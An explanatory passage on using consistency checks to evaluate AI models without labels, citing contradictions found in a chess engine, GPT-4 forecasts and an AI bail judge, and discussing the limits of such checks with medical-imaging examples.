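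Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, which a record can't do. In a test of legal decisions, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record. The chess result is the most striking because no human player is strong enough to check the engine's evaluations.

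A model's contradictions set a minimum for its error rate but no maximum, just as disagreements between two experts do. If a model changes its answer on 60 of 1,000 X-rays when someone brightens the image slightly, its average error rate across the two versions is at least 3%. But the check can't detect errors the model makes in both versions, such as missing every tumour behind the heart.

Training a model to be consistent could even make the check less useful. The model might learn to give the right answer both times or to repeat the wrong one. The inconsistencies would disappear either way, and only true labels would show which had happened.

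Consistency checks can find contradictions without labels, but they don't show which answer is wrong. They also depend on someone choosing rules that hold. For example, flipping a photograph of a mole from left to right shouldn't change the diagnosis, but flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, as in a rare condition, so a model that changes its answer may be right to do so.
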